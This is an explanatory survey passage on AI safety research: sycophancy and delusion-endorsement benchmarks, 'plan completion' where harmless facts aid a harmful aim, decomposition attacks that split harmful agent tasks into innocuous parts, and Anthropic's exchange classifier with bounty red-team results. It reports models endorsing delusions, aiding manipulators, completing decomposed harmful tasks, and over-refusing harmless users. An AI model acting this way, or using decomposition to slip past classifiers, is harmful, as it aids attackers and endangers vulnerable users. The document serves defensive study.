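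GPT-4o is now old, so the chat logs alone don't show how newer models would respond. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from 18 of the original users' conversations to models available in spring 2026. Each model received the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. A judge model scored that reply, and the test moved on to the user's next message with the original transcript unchanged. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behavior, and the last row gives the rates for the replies the users actually received.

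| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Facilitated violence | Discouraged violence | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 51.0 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 4.6 | 14.9 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 14.9 | 20.6 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 30.0 |
| Original replies | 85.4 | 14.6 | 19.1 | 28.0 |

GPT-4o's new replies are a better baseline than the original replies. The researchers picked excerpts where the chatbot had behaved in a particular way, so almost any new set of replies would show less of that behavior. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed delusions much less often than GPT-4o did in its new replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro only slightly less often, and Grok 4.20 considerably more often. The figures for facilitating violence are less certain because the excerpts came from only four users.

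GPT-5.4's scores also indicate that a model can be encouraging without accepting a false belief. GPT-5.4 gave positive affirmation in 61.7% of replies in the excerpts chosen to test for that, but endorsed a delusion in only 1.2% of replies in the excerpts chosen to test for delusions. The two rates come from different excerpts, so they aren't strictly comparable. The model's replies became less safe in longer conversations, where adding 350 messages of history raised the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

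The test is artificial in some ways. The earlier replies in each excerpt came from a different chatbot that was often already playing along with the delusion, and a newer model might never have let the conversation get that far. But the models also ran without the memory features and hidden instructions of the real products, which may partly explain why GPT-4o behaved better in the test than in the original conversations.

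### The objection that these measures penalize empathy

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, September 2026) argues that common tests of sycophancy penalize models for kindness. It mainly criticizes ELEPHANT, which counts acknowledging a user's feelings toward its sycophancy score. The paper gives the example of someone who has just been humiliated for believing that the earth is flat and needs some kindness, even though the belief is wrong. Training a model to do well on such a test could make it cold to this person, even if it is correct about the earth.

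The objection is sound for any score that combines warmth with agreement. It is weaker against the *Science* paper's main result, which is about whether models affirmed what users had done. It is very weak against the counts of encouraged violence, because a model can be kind to someone without endorsing their plan to hurt another person.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) uses the psychiatric term "non-collusive empathy" for acknowledging what a person is going through without agreeing with their delusion. The study simulated pairs of conversations in which the same invented person showed the same level of distress, once with a delusion and once without. When there was a delusion, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in fewer than 5% of their replies, while four open-weight models did so in 41% to 61%.

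The data suggest that accepting the user's premises is a danger more specific to delusional conversations than emotional validation is. In those conversations, models that went longer without challenging a premise were less likely to direct the user to help (a correlation of −0.44). In conversations without delusions, the relationship was weakly positive (0.26). Long runs of emotional validation went with fewer referrals in both kinds of conversation, so warmth may carry its own risk. These correlations come from simulated conversations and don't establish that either behavior reduced referrals.

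FIGS gives each conversation two scores. The sycophancy score measures whether the model's judgments follow the evidence, and the validation score measures whether it accurately acknowledges what the user has shared and respects their choices. For example, a manager is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and suspects it was deliberate. A reply that explains why the missed deadline doesn't prove intent, but ignores the frustration, fails on validation. A reply that sympathizes and agrees that the colleague did it on purpose fails on sycophancy. If the manager then produces a verified message in which the colleague admits missing the deadline on purpose, the model should now agree. In the formula, the new evidence has lowered d(x), so a high A(x,y) is no longer a problem.

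The benchmark has 500 scenarios, 390 for sycophancy and 110 for validation. In each one, a simulated user sends five messages and adapts them to the model's replies, often by repeating a request or pushing back. A judge model then reads the whole conversation and scores it from 1 (a pass) to 4. To score sycophancy, the judge finds the strongest sentence in the user's favor and considers what would change without it. If the recommendation would stay the same, the failure is minor. To score validation, the judge ignores the warm words and checks whether what remains responds to the person who shared the feeling, so a model can't pass just by adding a stock phrase of sympathy.

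With ordinary instructions, the eight models tested were often sycophantic and, except for Grok 4.6, rarely cold. Sycophancy failures ranged from 26.2% of scenarios for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. Grok 4.6 failed on validation in 26.4% of scenarios, and the other seven models in 5.5% or fewer. The sycophancy rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. They also drafted two candidates for each scenario and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept the one it failed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is also one of the eight models tested, so its failure rate of 42.3% may be especially inflated.

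Telling the models to prioritize accuracy reduced sycophancy but made their replies colder. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, while its validation failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4% and validation failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A test that measured only sycophancy would have shown only improvement for both models.

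In a third set of instructions, the researchers told the models to be accurate and proportionately warm. GPT-6 Astra then failed on sycophancy in 8.2% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 24.9%, and neither was colder than with ordinary instructions. The researchers had tuned these instructions to their own scoring rules, so the result may not carry over to other tests. It still weakens the idea that a model has to be cold to avoid endorsing false beliefs.

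## Plan completion: supplying the harmless piece a harmful plan lacks

Suppose a user writes, "My neighbor won't move his boat, so tonight I'm going to sink it. What time does it get dark?" The reply "About 7:40" gives the user a missing piece of the plan, though it doesn't endorse the plan. Anyone might want to know when it gets dark, and an output-only classifier would give the reply the same score whoever had asked.

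An output completes a plan when it meets three conditions. First, the context shows a harmful aim, or a user whom ordinary help could hurt. Second, the output is information or help people usually want for harmless reasons. Third, it moves the plan forward or brings the vulnerable user closer to harm. If the user hadn't mentioned the boat, the question would just be about the evening. If the reply explained how to sink a boat unnoticed, the text would look suspicious by itself, and an output-only classifier might catch it. If the user had asked for the capital of Peru, the answer wouldn't help the plan.

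Plan completion differs from endorsement because an assistant can help with a plan without approving of it. The reply "Please don't do that, someone could get hurt. It gets dark about 7:40" opposes the plan but still gives the user the missing information, so a test for sycophancy would pass it. A reply like "Good, he deserves it" endorses the plan but gives the user nothing to work with. Plan completion also differs from a decomposed request, where the user would ask about nightfall in one conversation and about boats in another, never mentioning the neighbor, so that neither conversation would show the aim.

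### Vulnerable users

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested how chatbots respond to people with serious mental health symptoms. The test used two messages for each of five symptoms, including suicidal thoughts, delusions and mania. In one message about suicidal thoughts, the user says they have just lost their job, then asks a factual question about places in New York City. A tourist could ask the same question, but the answer could help someone attempt suicide. In one run, GPT-4o expressed sympathy about the job, suggested contacting a mental health professional, and then answered the question.

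To give the models a fair chance, the researchers wrote instructions based on ten clinical guides and manuals, which improved the results considerably. In some runs they also placed the message after 50 or more turns of a real therapy transcript from a client with the same symptom. GPT-4o then checked each response against a yes-or-no question, such as whether it supplied the requested facts. Two team members labelled 100 responses by hand to validate these checks, with an agreement score of 0.96 out of 1.

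GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time. Across all symptoms, their rate was below 80%, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. Five commercial therapy chatbots responded appropriately about 50% of the time, though each answered only ten messages. Two of the five answered the question about New York.

The overall rates mix plan completion with endorsement, because the messages about delusions mostly test whether a chatbot plays along. Losing a job is also weak evidence that someone is suicidal, so the models arguably had too little to go on. But the transcripts supplied much more evidence, and adding them improved the responses only slightly. The models are also old. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that its updated model fell short of the company's own standards 65%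 to 80% less often, but that figure covers many kinds of failure and doesn't measure plan completion separately.

A user can be vulnerable without being in crisis. In an example from Kempermann and colleagues, someone asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the chatbot recommends exercise and a moderate cut in calories. This is sensible advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could contribute to a relapse in a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. Neither user has a harmful plan in the usual sense, and both get the same reply, so the danger depends entirely on who follows it.

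When the judge model was given the user's profile, its safety ratings for the most vulnerable users fell from 5 to 3 out of 7, with similar drops for health and financial advice. It rated each answer on how likely and severe the harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. For moderately vulnerable users, ratings fell by almost a point for health advice but very little for financial advice, perhaps because a generic financial answer already allows for some debt and a tight budget.

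Telling the chatbots up to five facts about the user closed only about half of this gap, whether users or professionals chose the facts. For each topic, 100 regular chatbot users ranked the facts they would be most likely to share, and ten professionals ranked the facts most relevant to safe advice. The two groups made similar choices, with an average of 3.75 of their top five facts in common even for financial questions, where the rankings differed more than for health. Real prompts could be less informative than these, because people may type less than they say they would. But the study also left out memory features, which carry facts between conversations, as OpenAI's safety summaries of May 2026 do for warning signs.

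### Users with a harmful aim

The aim is much clearer in *MTMCS-Bench*, where a user sends three messages about a picture. In its "context-switch" dialogues, the user first reveals a harmful aim, such as pushing someone off the cliff in the photo, then asks ordinary questions in the next two messages, such as which rocks look unstable. Each dialogue also has a harmless version, with the same later questions but a first message about safety precautions. In the cliff example, answering the questions then helps keep people away from the edge. A good model should answer them in the harmless version and decline them in the harmful one.

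The models picked the user's aim from four options and, separately, replied to the dialogue. GPT-5-mini scored the replies from 1 to 5, for safety in the harmful version and for helpfulness in the twin. The table gives results for six of the 15 models.

| Model | Identified harmful aim (%) | Identified harmless aim (%) | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3 | 86.8 | 4.50 | 4.15 |
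| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.5 | 75.6 | 4.50 | 3.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 73.0 | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.5 | 89.7 | 3.57 | 2.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8 | 86.1 | 2.85 | 3.65 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 80.0 | 90.1 | 2.27 | 3.19 |

GPT-4.1 identified the harmful aim in 88% of dialogues but scored only 2.85 for safety, and the gap was even wider for Llama 3.2 90B. These models could usually recognize the aim when asked about it, but often didn't take it into account when simply answering the user. The multiple-choice test is easier in one respect, because it lists the correct aim among the options. Still, the gap suggests that a model given the context won't necessarily use it.

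The safety score covers the whole dialogue, including the reply to the openly harmful first message, so it doesn't measure plan completion alone. GPT-5-mini was also one of the 15 models tested, which might have helped its own score (4.22 for safety), although the benchmark's paper reports that its judgments were consistent with human judgments.

The benchmark's other dialogues, called context-switch dialogues, start innocently and reveal the harmful aim only in the last message. These were harder. GPT-5.2 identified the harmful aim in 75% of them and scored 3.40 for safety. The researchers also made a text version of every dialogue, with a written description in place of the picture. Llama 3.2 90B and Claude Opus 4.5 were more cautious with the picture than with the description, but in the context-switch dialogues the picture also made Opus clearly less helpful to harmless users.

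Sometimes the plan is to manipulate another person over weeks or months, and almost every step looks like ordinary social life. An AI agent might remember what someone is lonely about, draft a warm message and schedule a follow-up. For *Agentic Relationship Harm*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) wrote 110 prompts about manipulative relationships and gave them to Llama 3.2, a small model running locally in agent software called OpenClaw. Half the prompts take the role of an "attacker" who wants help with things like making a false story more believable. The other half take the role of a possible victim who wants to know, for example, whether to worry about a new friend's inconsistent stories.

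According to the judge model, GPT-4o-mini, the agent gave harmful help in response to 69% of attacker prompts and 2% of victim prompts. A general instruction to be safe lowered the attacker rate only to 60%, because the replies often became gentler but still supported the manipulative goal. When one attacker asked how to regain control of a conversation with someone who was pulling away, the agent still treated control as a reasonable goal.

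The paper lists a much lower rate for attacker prompts, 36.4%, under a second judge, GPT-5.4, but that figure probably covers the victim prompts too. The same row gives 48.2% for protective replies, which is a whole number of replies out of 110 prompts but not out of the 55 attacker prompts. GPT-5.4 found no harmful help in replies to the victim prompts, so its rate for attacker prompts alone would be about 73%, close to the first judge's. Neither judge's figure is precise, because three human annotators agreed only moderately on which replies were harmful (0.49, where 1 is perfect). We also can't infer much about large commercial models from a small local one.

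### If the fact is one search away

Most of these answers contain nothing secret, a point OpenAI has used in its own defense. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into the company over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that Uthmeier said the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT about weapons and when the campus would be busy. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available in public sources and had not encouraged harm.

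OpenAI also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned when it asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* includes a statement from authorities that ChatGPT also told him what could bring an attack more media attention. If so, part of the conversation was openly about attacks. The order of the messages matters because a question about busy hours is much stronger evidence of a plan if the user has already mentioned an attack.

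When the user's aim is clear, as it is with the boat, the defense that the information is public depends on three premises: the fact is easy to find, the user would find it anyway, and an answer is harmful only if it makes things worse than they would have been without it. If all three are true, the answer does no harm.

The fact is often easy to find, and the time it gets dark certainly is. The premise is weaker when a chatbot does some of the work. A search engine can show a swindler articles about what makes a story convincing, but it won't rewrite the swindler's own story and adapt it to what the target said last week. A user also may not know which fact to look for until a chatbot mentions it.

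It is less certain that the user would go and find the fact elsewhere. A determined person will, but someone who is in despair, or furious about a boat, might not bother, and the mood could pass. We can use invented numbers to see how much this matters. Suppose a plan succeeds 40% of the time with the fact and 10% without it, 95% of users who don't get the fact from the chatbot find it elsewhere, and an attempt to talk the user out of the plan works 10% of the time.

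| Reply | Plans that succeed (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Gives the fact | 40 |
| Withholds the fact | 38.5 |
| Gives the fact and tries to dissuade | 36 |
| Withholds the fact and tries to dissuade | about 35 |

Withholding the fact prevents only one or two successes, while trying to dissuade the user prevents four, even if the chatbot also answers. But if only half of the users would look elsewhere, withholding the fact would prevent 15. The table may also overstate the benefit of replies that both answer and dissuade, because giving the fact could undermine the plea. GPT-4o's reply to the user who had lost a job had this problem.

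The table also shows that the usual comparison, between answering and refusing a user who then searches, omits a better option. The chatbot can respond to the user's mention of losing their job, which a search engine can't do because it receives only the question about New York. An answer that ignores the job loss misses a chance to intervene, and that harm doesn't depend on how easy the fact is to find.

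A company can sometimes also intervene outside the conversation. Michigan Public cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's systems flagged posts by the alleged shooter in a 2026 attack in British Columbia that killed eight people. Staff considered alerting the police, but the company decided not to.

Another objection to the premise that an answer is harmful only if it makes a difference is that giving it can still be complicity. It is wrong to lend a ladder to a man who says he is going to burgle a house, even if the neighbors would have lent him theirs. Uthmeier took a similar view of ChatGPT, saying that prosecutors would have charged a person with murder for giving the same answers, although he acknowledged uncertainty about whether OpenAI is criminally liable. If every AI company would answer, the premise also lets each one say that its own answer changed nothing, even though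 together they make the fact easy to get.

A defender of the premise can fairly reply that complicity is about blame, not harm, but whoever labels data for a classifier has to choose between the two. If "harmful" means that the reply made a difference, the label for "About 7:40" depends on what is on the web, and nearly every public fact will count as harmless. If it means knowingly helping, the label depends on the conversation. Moore and colleagues, Tan and colleagues and *MTMCS-Bench* all use something close to the second standard, since they count a reply as a failure whether or not the user could have looked the answer up. Their failure rates therefore measure how often models help, and not helping could prevent harm in far fewer cases.

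### The cost of suspicion

When the aim is uncertain, most people who receive a cautious reply will be innocent. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of suicide or self-harm risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Suppose, as a generous guess, that these users are 20 times as likely as others to mention a lost job and then ask that question about New York. Only about 3% of the people who send the message would then be at risk.

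Let p be the chance that the user is at risk, B the benefit of a cautious reply to such a user, and C its cost to anyone else. Caution is worthwhile on average if

p · B > (1 − p) · C

With p at 3%, the benefit of a precaution has to be at least about 33 times the burden it imposes. Asking how the user is coping before answering delays a tourist by a few seconds and could save the life of someone at risk. A flat refusal inconveniences the tourist more and helps the person at risk less, since it may not respond to their distress at all. Safe-completion training, which rewards models for giving whatever help is safe instead of just refusing, aims for this middle ground. For a minor harm, such as a prank, a 3% suspicion probably wouldn't justify even the extra question.

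In the context-switch dialogues of *MTMCS-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.5 was quite safe but scored only 2.75 for helpfulness in the harmless twins, and it misidentified the user's aim in 27% of them. GPT-5.2 did better on both safety and helpfulness, so a model can be that safe without losing as much helpfulness. *MTMCS-Bench* also tests five defenses on a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Adding a defensive prompt raised its safety score from 2.87 to 4.05 and its helpfulness slightly, from 3.65 to 3.84. But its accuracy at naming the harmful aim fell from 76% to 54%, so the prompt may have changed how the model replies more than how well it recognizes harm. A method that used a reward model to steer the replies raised safety to 3.53 but cut helpfulness to 2.77.

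A safeguard can also block help for the people it should protect. Tan and colleagues built a filter that blocks replies when the judge model marks them as harmful or as using certain manipulative tactics. One version had no information about which prompts came from attackers, and it blocked 38 replies to attackers and one to a possible victim. The possible victim had asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to claim that nobody else understood them. The agent explained the tactic in detail, and the filter blocked the explanation because it mentioned the tactic. With the filter on, the judge found no harmful help, but this result is partly circular because the same judge had decided what to block.

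## Answers to decomposed requests

To define a decomposed request, such as separate questions about nightfall and boats from the user who wants to sink one, let h be a harmful aim, let q₁ to q_k be the requests someone makes in pursuit of it, and let a₁ to a_k be the answers. Let V(S) be 1 if the answers in the set S, along with what the person already knows, are enough to achieve h, and 0 if they aren't. The requests are a decomposition of h if

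V({a₁, …, a_k}) = 1, but V({a_i}) = 0 for every i

V takes a set of answers as input, so the harm is a property of the whole set. Adding up the harm of each answer gives zero, even when the set is enough to sink a boat. We can't attribute the harm to the answer that completed the set either, because the person could have asked the same questions in another order, and a different answer would have come last.

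Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the same point about the abilities of AI agents. Two agents that can't reach a forbidden goal alone can reach it together if the goal requires something from both. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known this. Spera also examined 900 records of ordinary tasks involving several software tools, and 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results at once. Combining separate answers is therefore normal and isn't by itself evidence of misuse.

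In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition. The service must refuse the whole task when asked directly, the person's own model must be unable to do the task without the service, and a classifier that sees any one of the requests alone should allow it. This excludes tasks for which the service makes no difference and requests that an ordinary classifier could block. Sun, Zhao and colleagues point out that better classification of single requests can't separate people who send the same one, so even an exchange classifier can't catch the tasks that remain, just as it can't catch the phishing email.

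### Averages that reveal a salary

Published statistics can combine in the same way. Suppose a company reports that its ten employees earn $52,000 on average. In another report, it gives an average of $50,000 for the nine who have worked there for more than a year. Neither figure reveals what anyone earns. But the ten salaries add up to $520,000 and the nine to $450,000, so the newcomer earns $70,000. In general, for n people,

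salary = n · (average for everyone) − (n − 1) · (average without that person)

OpenDP's *Differencing Attack*, a tutorial on privacy software, uses this formula on California income records to recover one person's exact income. It notes that the separate queries look more innocent than a direct question about the person, and that nobody can anticipate in general how more complex combinations could expose someone.

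In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork considers two questions about a medical database: how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. The difference between the answers reveals whether Mr. X has the trait, even though the database has worked correctly. The database could check each new question against the earlier ones, but Dwork objects that this is computationally infeasible and that a refusal can itself disclose something. For example, if the database refuses the second question only when Mr. X has the trait, the refusal reveals that he has it.

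The company at least knows which facts it wants to protect, while a chatbot's developer would have to list every harmful aim that a set of answers might serve.

### Harm as information gained

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied this reasoning to language models. They describe a forbidden text w as a collection of permitted pieces, e₁ to e_n, and a structure S that determines how the pieces fit together:

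w = S(e₁, …, e_n)

A filter that reads one output at a time checks only whether that output is permitted. If someone splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and asks for each in a separate conversation, every piece passes because the filter has no information about how they fit together. The paper credits Isaac Asimov with describing a similar loophole in his Three Laws of Robotics, in which several robots each do something apparently innocent and together poison a person.

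How much harm a set of answers does depends on how much it adds to what the person already knew. For example, a filter can't stop someone from requesting a text one letter at a time, because a useful model has to be able to write letters. But a person who knows which letters to request, and in what order, already has the text, so the answers add nothing. The paper acknowledges this limit to its argument.

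Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure that addition. Suppose someone wants the answer to a forbidden question. Let p₀ be their confidence in the correct answer before they use the model, and p₁ their confidence afterward. Then

leakage = p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀)

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but its leakage is only 0.02, because the person still has almost no idea which answer is right.

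To test this measure, the researchers used multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry that a guard model had flagged as unsafe. A small model typically asked a larger one six related questions, while guard models checked the questions and replies. On the 35 biology questions, the average leakage was 0.59 with one small model and 0.95 with another. A rise from 25% confidence to 64% is a leakage of 0.60. The guards flagged an average of 0.03 interactions per attempt with the first small model and 0.34 with the second, so most attempts raised no flag.

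A service could try to keep the expected leakage from any single answer below some limit ε. The paper then bounds the total from k answers:

total leakage ≤ k · ε + D

D measures how strongly the answers depend on one another once the answer to the forbidden question is fixed. If D is zero, ten answers together leak at most ten times the limit for one. In the salary example, D is large because both averages depend on everyone else's pay, even with the newcomer's salary fixed. Someone who combines two averages that each reveal very little can therefore work out the exact salary.

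The bound assumes that the service judges each answer without knowing about earlier conversations. It also requires a list of forbidden questions and a description of what people might already believe about them, which no company really has.

The proof also has a gap. The paper's leakage counts only what people learn about forbidden answers, but the last step of the proof treats that sum as if it covered every possible answer. Suppose a forbidden claim is true with probability 10%. If it is true, one harmless question gets the reply "no" and another gets "yes". If it is false, both get the same reply, which is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". One reply can raise a person's confidence in the claim only to 18%, but the two together can raise it to 100%. The expected leakage is about 0.06 for each reply, and D is zero under the paper's definition, so the bound for the pair is 0.12. The pair's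 expected leakage is actually about 0.23. Counting every possible answer repairs the bound, since D then includes the matching replies that occur when the claim is false.

Limiting leakage also makes the model less useful. As an illustration, the paper describes a service that gives the model's real answer with probability t and a blank one otherwise. If L is the largest expected leakage from any single answer, the service meets its limit when

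t = min(ε / L, 1)

Blank answers are useless to honest users, so the model keeps only a fraction t of its usefulness. Suppose L is 0.5 and ten answers must leak no more than 0.5 in total. Even if D is zero, ε has to be 0.05, so t is 0.1 and honest users get a real answer one time in ten.

A smarter mechanism could do better, but the paper derives a limit on what honest users can learn from any mechanism that keeps leakage below ε. They can learn much more than ε only if their question differs enough from the forbidden one or if the answer makes a permitted conclusion more likely. Someone asking about ferns loses little information under this limit, while a toxicologist whose question is nearly the same as a poisoner's loses almost all of it.

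### Agents given one part at a time

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured how often AI agents complete harmful tasks they receive in parts. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 tasks, such as falsifying audit records or stealing data, in a test environment with working databases, code repositories and cloud storage. Each task has three to nine parts, with an average of six and a total of 1,522 across the benchmark. The agents received each part with no memory of the others, but their changes to files and databases remained.

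To check that the parts were harmless alone, the researchers showed each one to three guard models without the rest of the task. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of them harmless, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and IBM's Granite Guardian 97.0%. One person labelled a random sample of 150 parts and agreed with the guard models on 94.7% to 98.7% of them. These checks covered the instructions, not the actions the agents took to carry them out. If a guard flags 3% of parts, each independently of the others, it will flag at least one part in about a sixth of the tasks.

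The table compares agents' results when they received the whole task at once with their results when they received it in parts. Refusing any part counts as a refusal, and completing a task means passing every check on the outcome.

| Agent | Refused whole task (%) | Refused any part (%) | Completed whole task (%) | Completed task in parts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
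| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Six of the seven agents refused around nine in ten whole tasks, so they usually recognized the harm when given the whole task. When they failed at a task split into parts, it was usually because of a mistake, such as a malformed database command. Refusals accounted for at most 32% of any agent's failures.

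GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than the much smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers attribute this to overthinking. The two larger models also refused more often, but not often enough to explain the whole gap.

The tasks were too hard for a weak model, even one that didn't refuse them. A version of Llama 3.1 8B without its refusal training attempted all 253 whole tasks and completed none. The exact rates are less certain for GPT-5, GLM-5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which the researchers ran only once. About a quarter of the checks also relied on GPT-4o's judgment, which matched a human's in 91% of sampled cases.

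A more important limitation is that the researchers designed the tasks to split easily into harmless-looking parts. The results show what happens when a harmful task is split this way, but not how many harmful tasks can be split.

### Can a rule for single answers work?

A rule for single answers can stop a decomposed request if the service refuses one necessary part to everyone who asks for it. In the salary example, the company could keep the second average private.

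Refusing one part of a decomposed request also turns away people who want that part for harmless reasons. Suppose a harmful plan needs four parts, and for each harmful request there are 50,000 harmless requests for the first part, 8,000 for the second, 900 for the third and 3 for the fourth. Refusing the fourth part stops the plan and turns away only three harmless requests for each harmful one. If the rarest part had 900 harmless requests instead, refusing it would be hard to defend. Refusal also fails to stop the plan if the person can substitute something else or get the missing part elsewhere.

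A defender of such rules could object that the hardest step, knowing which parts to request and how to combine them, may remain hard. Planning wasn't much of a barrier in DecompBench, where a language model did it, but those tasks involved operating office software, which is very different from delicate laboratory work.

The necessary information also has to exist somewhere. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, make this condition explicit. Let R be the probability that a model's answers combine into something forbidden, and R* the same probability for ideal answers that match the patterns in the training data perfectly. They prove that

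|R − R*| ≤ √(k · Δ / 2)

Here Δ is the model's excess loss per answer, a measure of how far its answers are from the ideal ones. If the training data lack a necessary ingredient, R* is low, and a model with a small Δ can't have a much higher risk. But the theorem probably puts little limit on the risk of real models. With five answers, the bound exceeds 1 once Δ is above 0.4, which is no constraint because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Δ covers a whole answer, so an excess loss of only 0.01 per token gives a 200-token answer a Δ of 2.

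The experiment is more informative about refusals. Eight models received five questions for each of 600 harmful aims, and they answered 89.7% of the questions without any refusal. Another model combined the answers, and four judge models compared the results. DeepSeek's chat model flatly refused 11.1% of the questions, and its combined answers were among the less useful for the harmful aims. GPT-5.2 flatly refused only 1.8% but partly refused 19.2%, and its combined answers remained among the more useful. This fits the idea that a flat refusal leaves a gap in the plan while a partial one may still fill it, though the two models differ in many other ways.

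Sometimes one part of a decomposed request has to carry the dangerous detail. A classifier can catch that part, so the request doesn't meet the conditions set by Sun, Zhao and colleagues. The claim that classifiers can't catch decomposed requests by checking one part at a time is therefore partly true by definition. We still need to know how many harmful aims can be split up without any part revealing them.

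How often a model refuses the parts of a decomposed request may vary by subject. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), which tested hazardous biology questions, GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the sub-questions and about 1% of the original questions. It left about half of the parts unanswered, while in DecompBench it refused a part in only 9.1% of tasks. Dangerous biology may be harder to divide into harmless parts than fraud or data theft. GPT-5 may also be more cautious about biology, including harmless questions.

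A user can also send the revealing part to a different model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied tasks that combine difficult but harmless work with easy but malicious work. A strong model did the difficult work, and a weaker model that was less likely to refuse did the rest. In one test, the task was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in 2% to 3% of cases and Claude 3 Opus alone in none, but together they succeeded in 43%, as judged by GPT-4.

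Combining the models helped less when the weaker model was already capable. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded in 25% of cases alone and 31% with Claude 3 Opus. But most of Llama 2 70B's successes depended on Claude's help, and Claude had received only ordinary programming requests. Claude's developer could have prevented those successes by making Claude refuse such requests from everyone, but even a complete record of Claude's conversations wouldn't have revealed the malicious part of the task.

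## Classifiers that read the prompt and the response together

An exchange classifier can use the deciding fact in the cases of the drowsy driver and the man with the boat because it is in the prompt, though not a fact that the user gave to a different model. The most thoroughly documented exchange classifier is Anthropic's, which is meant to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It replaced a system that scored outputs on their own, so Anthropic's tests offer a rare comparison of the two designs.

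### How Anthropic's classifier works

The older system had two classifiers, one that read the prompt and one that read only the output as Claude wrote it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that this pair missed some harmful content that made sense only alongside the prompt. They replaced both with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange.

The exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone. If the prompt passes, Claude starts writing, and the classifier rescores the exchange each time a small batch of tokens arrives, with the prompt still in view. Let x be the prompt and y₁…y_t the response up to token t. The system stops Claude if

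max over t of s(x, y₁…y_t) ≥ threshold

When t is 0, the score covers the prompt alone. Because the system acts on the highest score so far, a long response creates many chances for a false alarm, and the threshold has to allow for that. The classifier saves its processing of the prompt so it doesn't have to repeat it for every batch.

Anthropic built the classifier by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, on synthetic examples. The researchers normally trained it to read prompts, but found that it also worked well on the prompt and response together, without special training on such pairs.

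### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

To compare the designs, Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for finding a single method of getting Claude to answer eight questions about these weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Language models graded the detail. The table includes two later versions of the exchange classifier, described below.

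| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Rate per million queries | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

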